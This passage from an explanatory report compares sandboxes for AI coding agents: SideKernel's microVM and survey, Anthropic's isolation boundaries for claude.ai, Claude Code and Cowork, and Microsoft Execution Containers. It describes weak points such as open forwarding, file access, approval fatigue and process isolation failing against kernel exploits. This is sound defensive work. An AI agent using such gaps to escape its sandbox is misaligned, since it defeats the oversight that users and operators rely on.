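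Renting suitable machines can also cost more. Edera wrote in January 2025 that a physical server from AWS started at over $4 an hour, and the smallest virtual machine at less than one cent. Because the server is much larger, the comparison exaggerates the price of isolation for an operator who can fill it. A small team with three agents would still pay about $2,900 a month for a server it mostly didn't use. Nested virtualization on a rented virtual machine would avoid that expense but run somewhat slower.

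### SideKernel: a microVM on a Mac

A developer with one laptop has no fleet to pay for, but has to set up the sandbox and put up with its inconveniences. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a microVM sandbox for Macs and a survey of why developers do without one.

When a user types `sclaude` in a project folder, SideKernel starts a small Linux virtual machine through Apple's Virtualization framework, shares the folder with it and runs Claude Code inside. A proxy on the Mac adds the user's Claude credentials to outgoing requests. If the agent starts a test web server, SideKernel automatically makes it available to the user's browser. The user can also drag in a file from another folder after approving the transfer, and use the `save` command to keep installed packages for the next session.

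These features are convenient because they open paths through the sandbox. The agent can change or delete anything in the shared folder, and a malicious program could use the automatic forwarding to expose a harmful service to Ana's Mac. Network access is open until she switches it off. After that, the agent can reach only Claude's own service, because SideKernel has no list of other permitted sites. The guest also cannot test Mac applications because it runs Linux.

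Prasakis gives no figures for start-up time, memory or speed. He compared SideKernel, which he built, with four other products on 23 features that he chose and scored himself. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each had 19 of the features, and Microsandbox, SmolVM and Shuru each had 12. A feature counted even if it was awkward to use, so the scores show what the products offer but very little about how pleasant they are.

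The survey's 80 participants came from Prasakis's professional contacts, a start-up community in Zurich, and online groups at Georgia Tech. Of the 68 who used coding agents, 26 ran them in an isolated environment, 7 had stopped doing so, and 35 never had. A third of the 68 worked in security, so Prasakis expects sandboxes to be rarer among developers in general.

Of the 33 current and former users, eight complained about having to set everything up from scratch, eight about networking and seven about sharing files. Only four said the sandbox was slow. The 35 who had never used a sandbox could choose several reasons for not doing so. Of these, 21 had never considered it, 11 knew of no good option, nine thought the benefit was not worth the effort, and four had looked into it and found it too difficult.

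Better usability might therefore keep people from giving up a sandbox, but it would do less for the larger group who had never thought of using one. A safe default in the agent itself might help them. Seven of the 35 said their agent's built-in sandbox was enough, which suggests the survey counted some people with at least some isolation as unprotected. Prasakis acknowledges that the sample is too small and informal to give a reliable rate of sandbox use.

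### Anthropic's three boundaries

Anthropic uses a different kind of isolation for each of its main agent products, based as much on the users as on speed.

| Product | Boundary | Main reason | Operating cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, deleted after the session | Protect the servers and separate customers; the code needs no access to a user's computer | Starting a container |
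| Claude Code | The operating system's own restrictions, on the user's computer | Developers need their files and tools, and can judge most commands | Little delay, but users must understand the commands they approve |
| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine on the user's computer | Office workers cannot be expected to judge commands | Booting a full virtual machine |

Claude Code at first asked for permission before it changed files, ran commands or used the network. These requests interrupted users very often. Users approved about 93% of them and became less attentive within weeks.

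Anthropic added a sandbox that lets the agent change files in the project folder without asking and blocks the network by default. Permission requests fell by 84%. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users. They also interrupt the agent more often, but interrupting works only if they notice when the agent goes wrong.

A company with many agents would save a lot of staff time. Suppose each of 1,000 agents asks one question an hour and a person needs 15 seconds to answer it properly. Answering them all would occupy more than four people full time. With 84% fewer questions, it would take one person 40 minutes of each hour. Both the rate and the 15 seconds are assumptions, and a question about an unfamiliar script could take much longer.

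Somebody also has to maintain the rules that replace permission questions. After the Cowork attack, Anthropic concluded that permitting a website means permitting every function it offers. Whoever adds a site to the list has to know what an agent could do there. A remote tool can also change after someone has approved it.

### Microsoft Execution Containers: one policy, several strengths

A company that copied Anthropic's approach might end up writing its rules three times, once for each kind of sandbox. Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) are meant to avoid this. A developer states what an agent may access, and Windows applies those limits through whichever kind of isolation suits the work. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue* describes four kinds, two of which were in the early preview in July 2026.

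| Kind of isolation | What it separates | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Code written by the agent, with limited files and network | Preview |
| Session | The agent from the user's desktop, clipboard, keyboard and mouse | Preview, only for agents that don't need to interact with a desktop |
| MicroVM | High-risk work, by means of the processor's virtualization features | Planned |
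| Linux container | Linux development tools on Windows | Planned |

GitHub's Copilot command-line agent already used process isolation, and NVIDIA had connected MXC to OpenShell for agents on Windows.

A shared policy saves work and makes it easier to move an agent to a stronger sandbox later. But a rule such as "no access to the key folder" is only as strong as the isolation that enforces it, and process isolation would probably not withstand a Windows kernel exploit. Operators therefore have to choose the isolation as carefully as the rules, though the strongest option was not yet available in the July preview.
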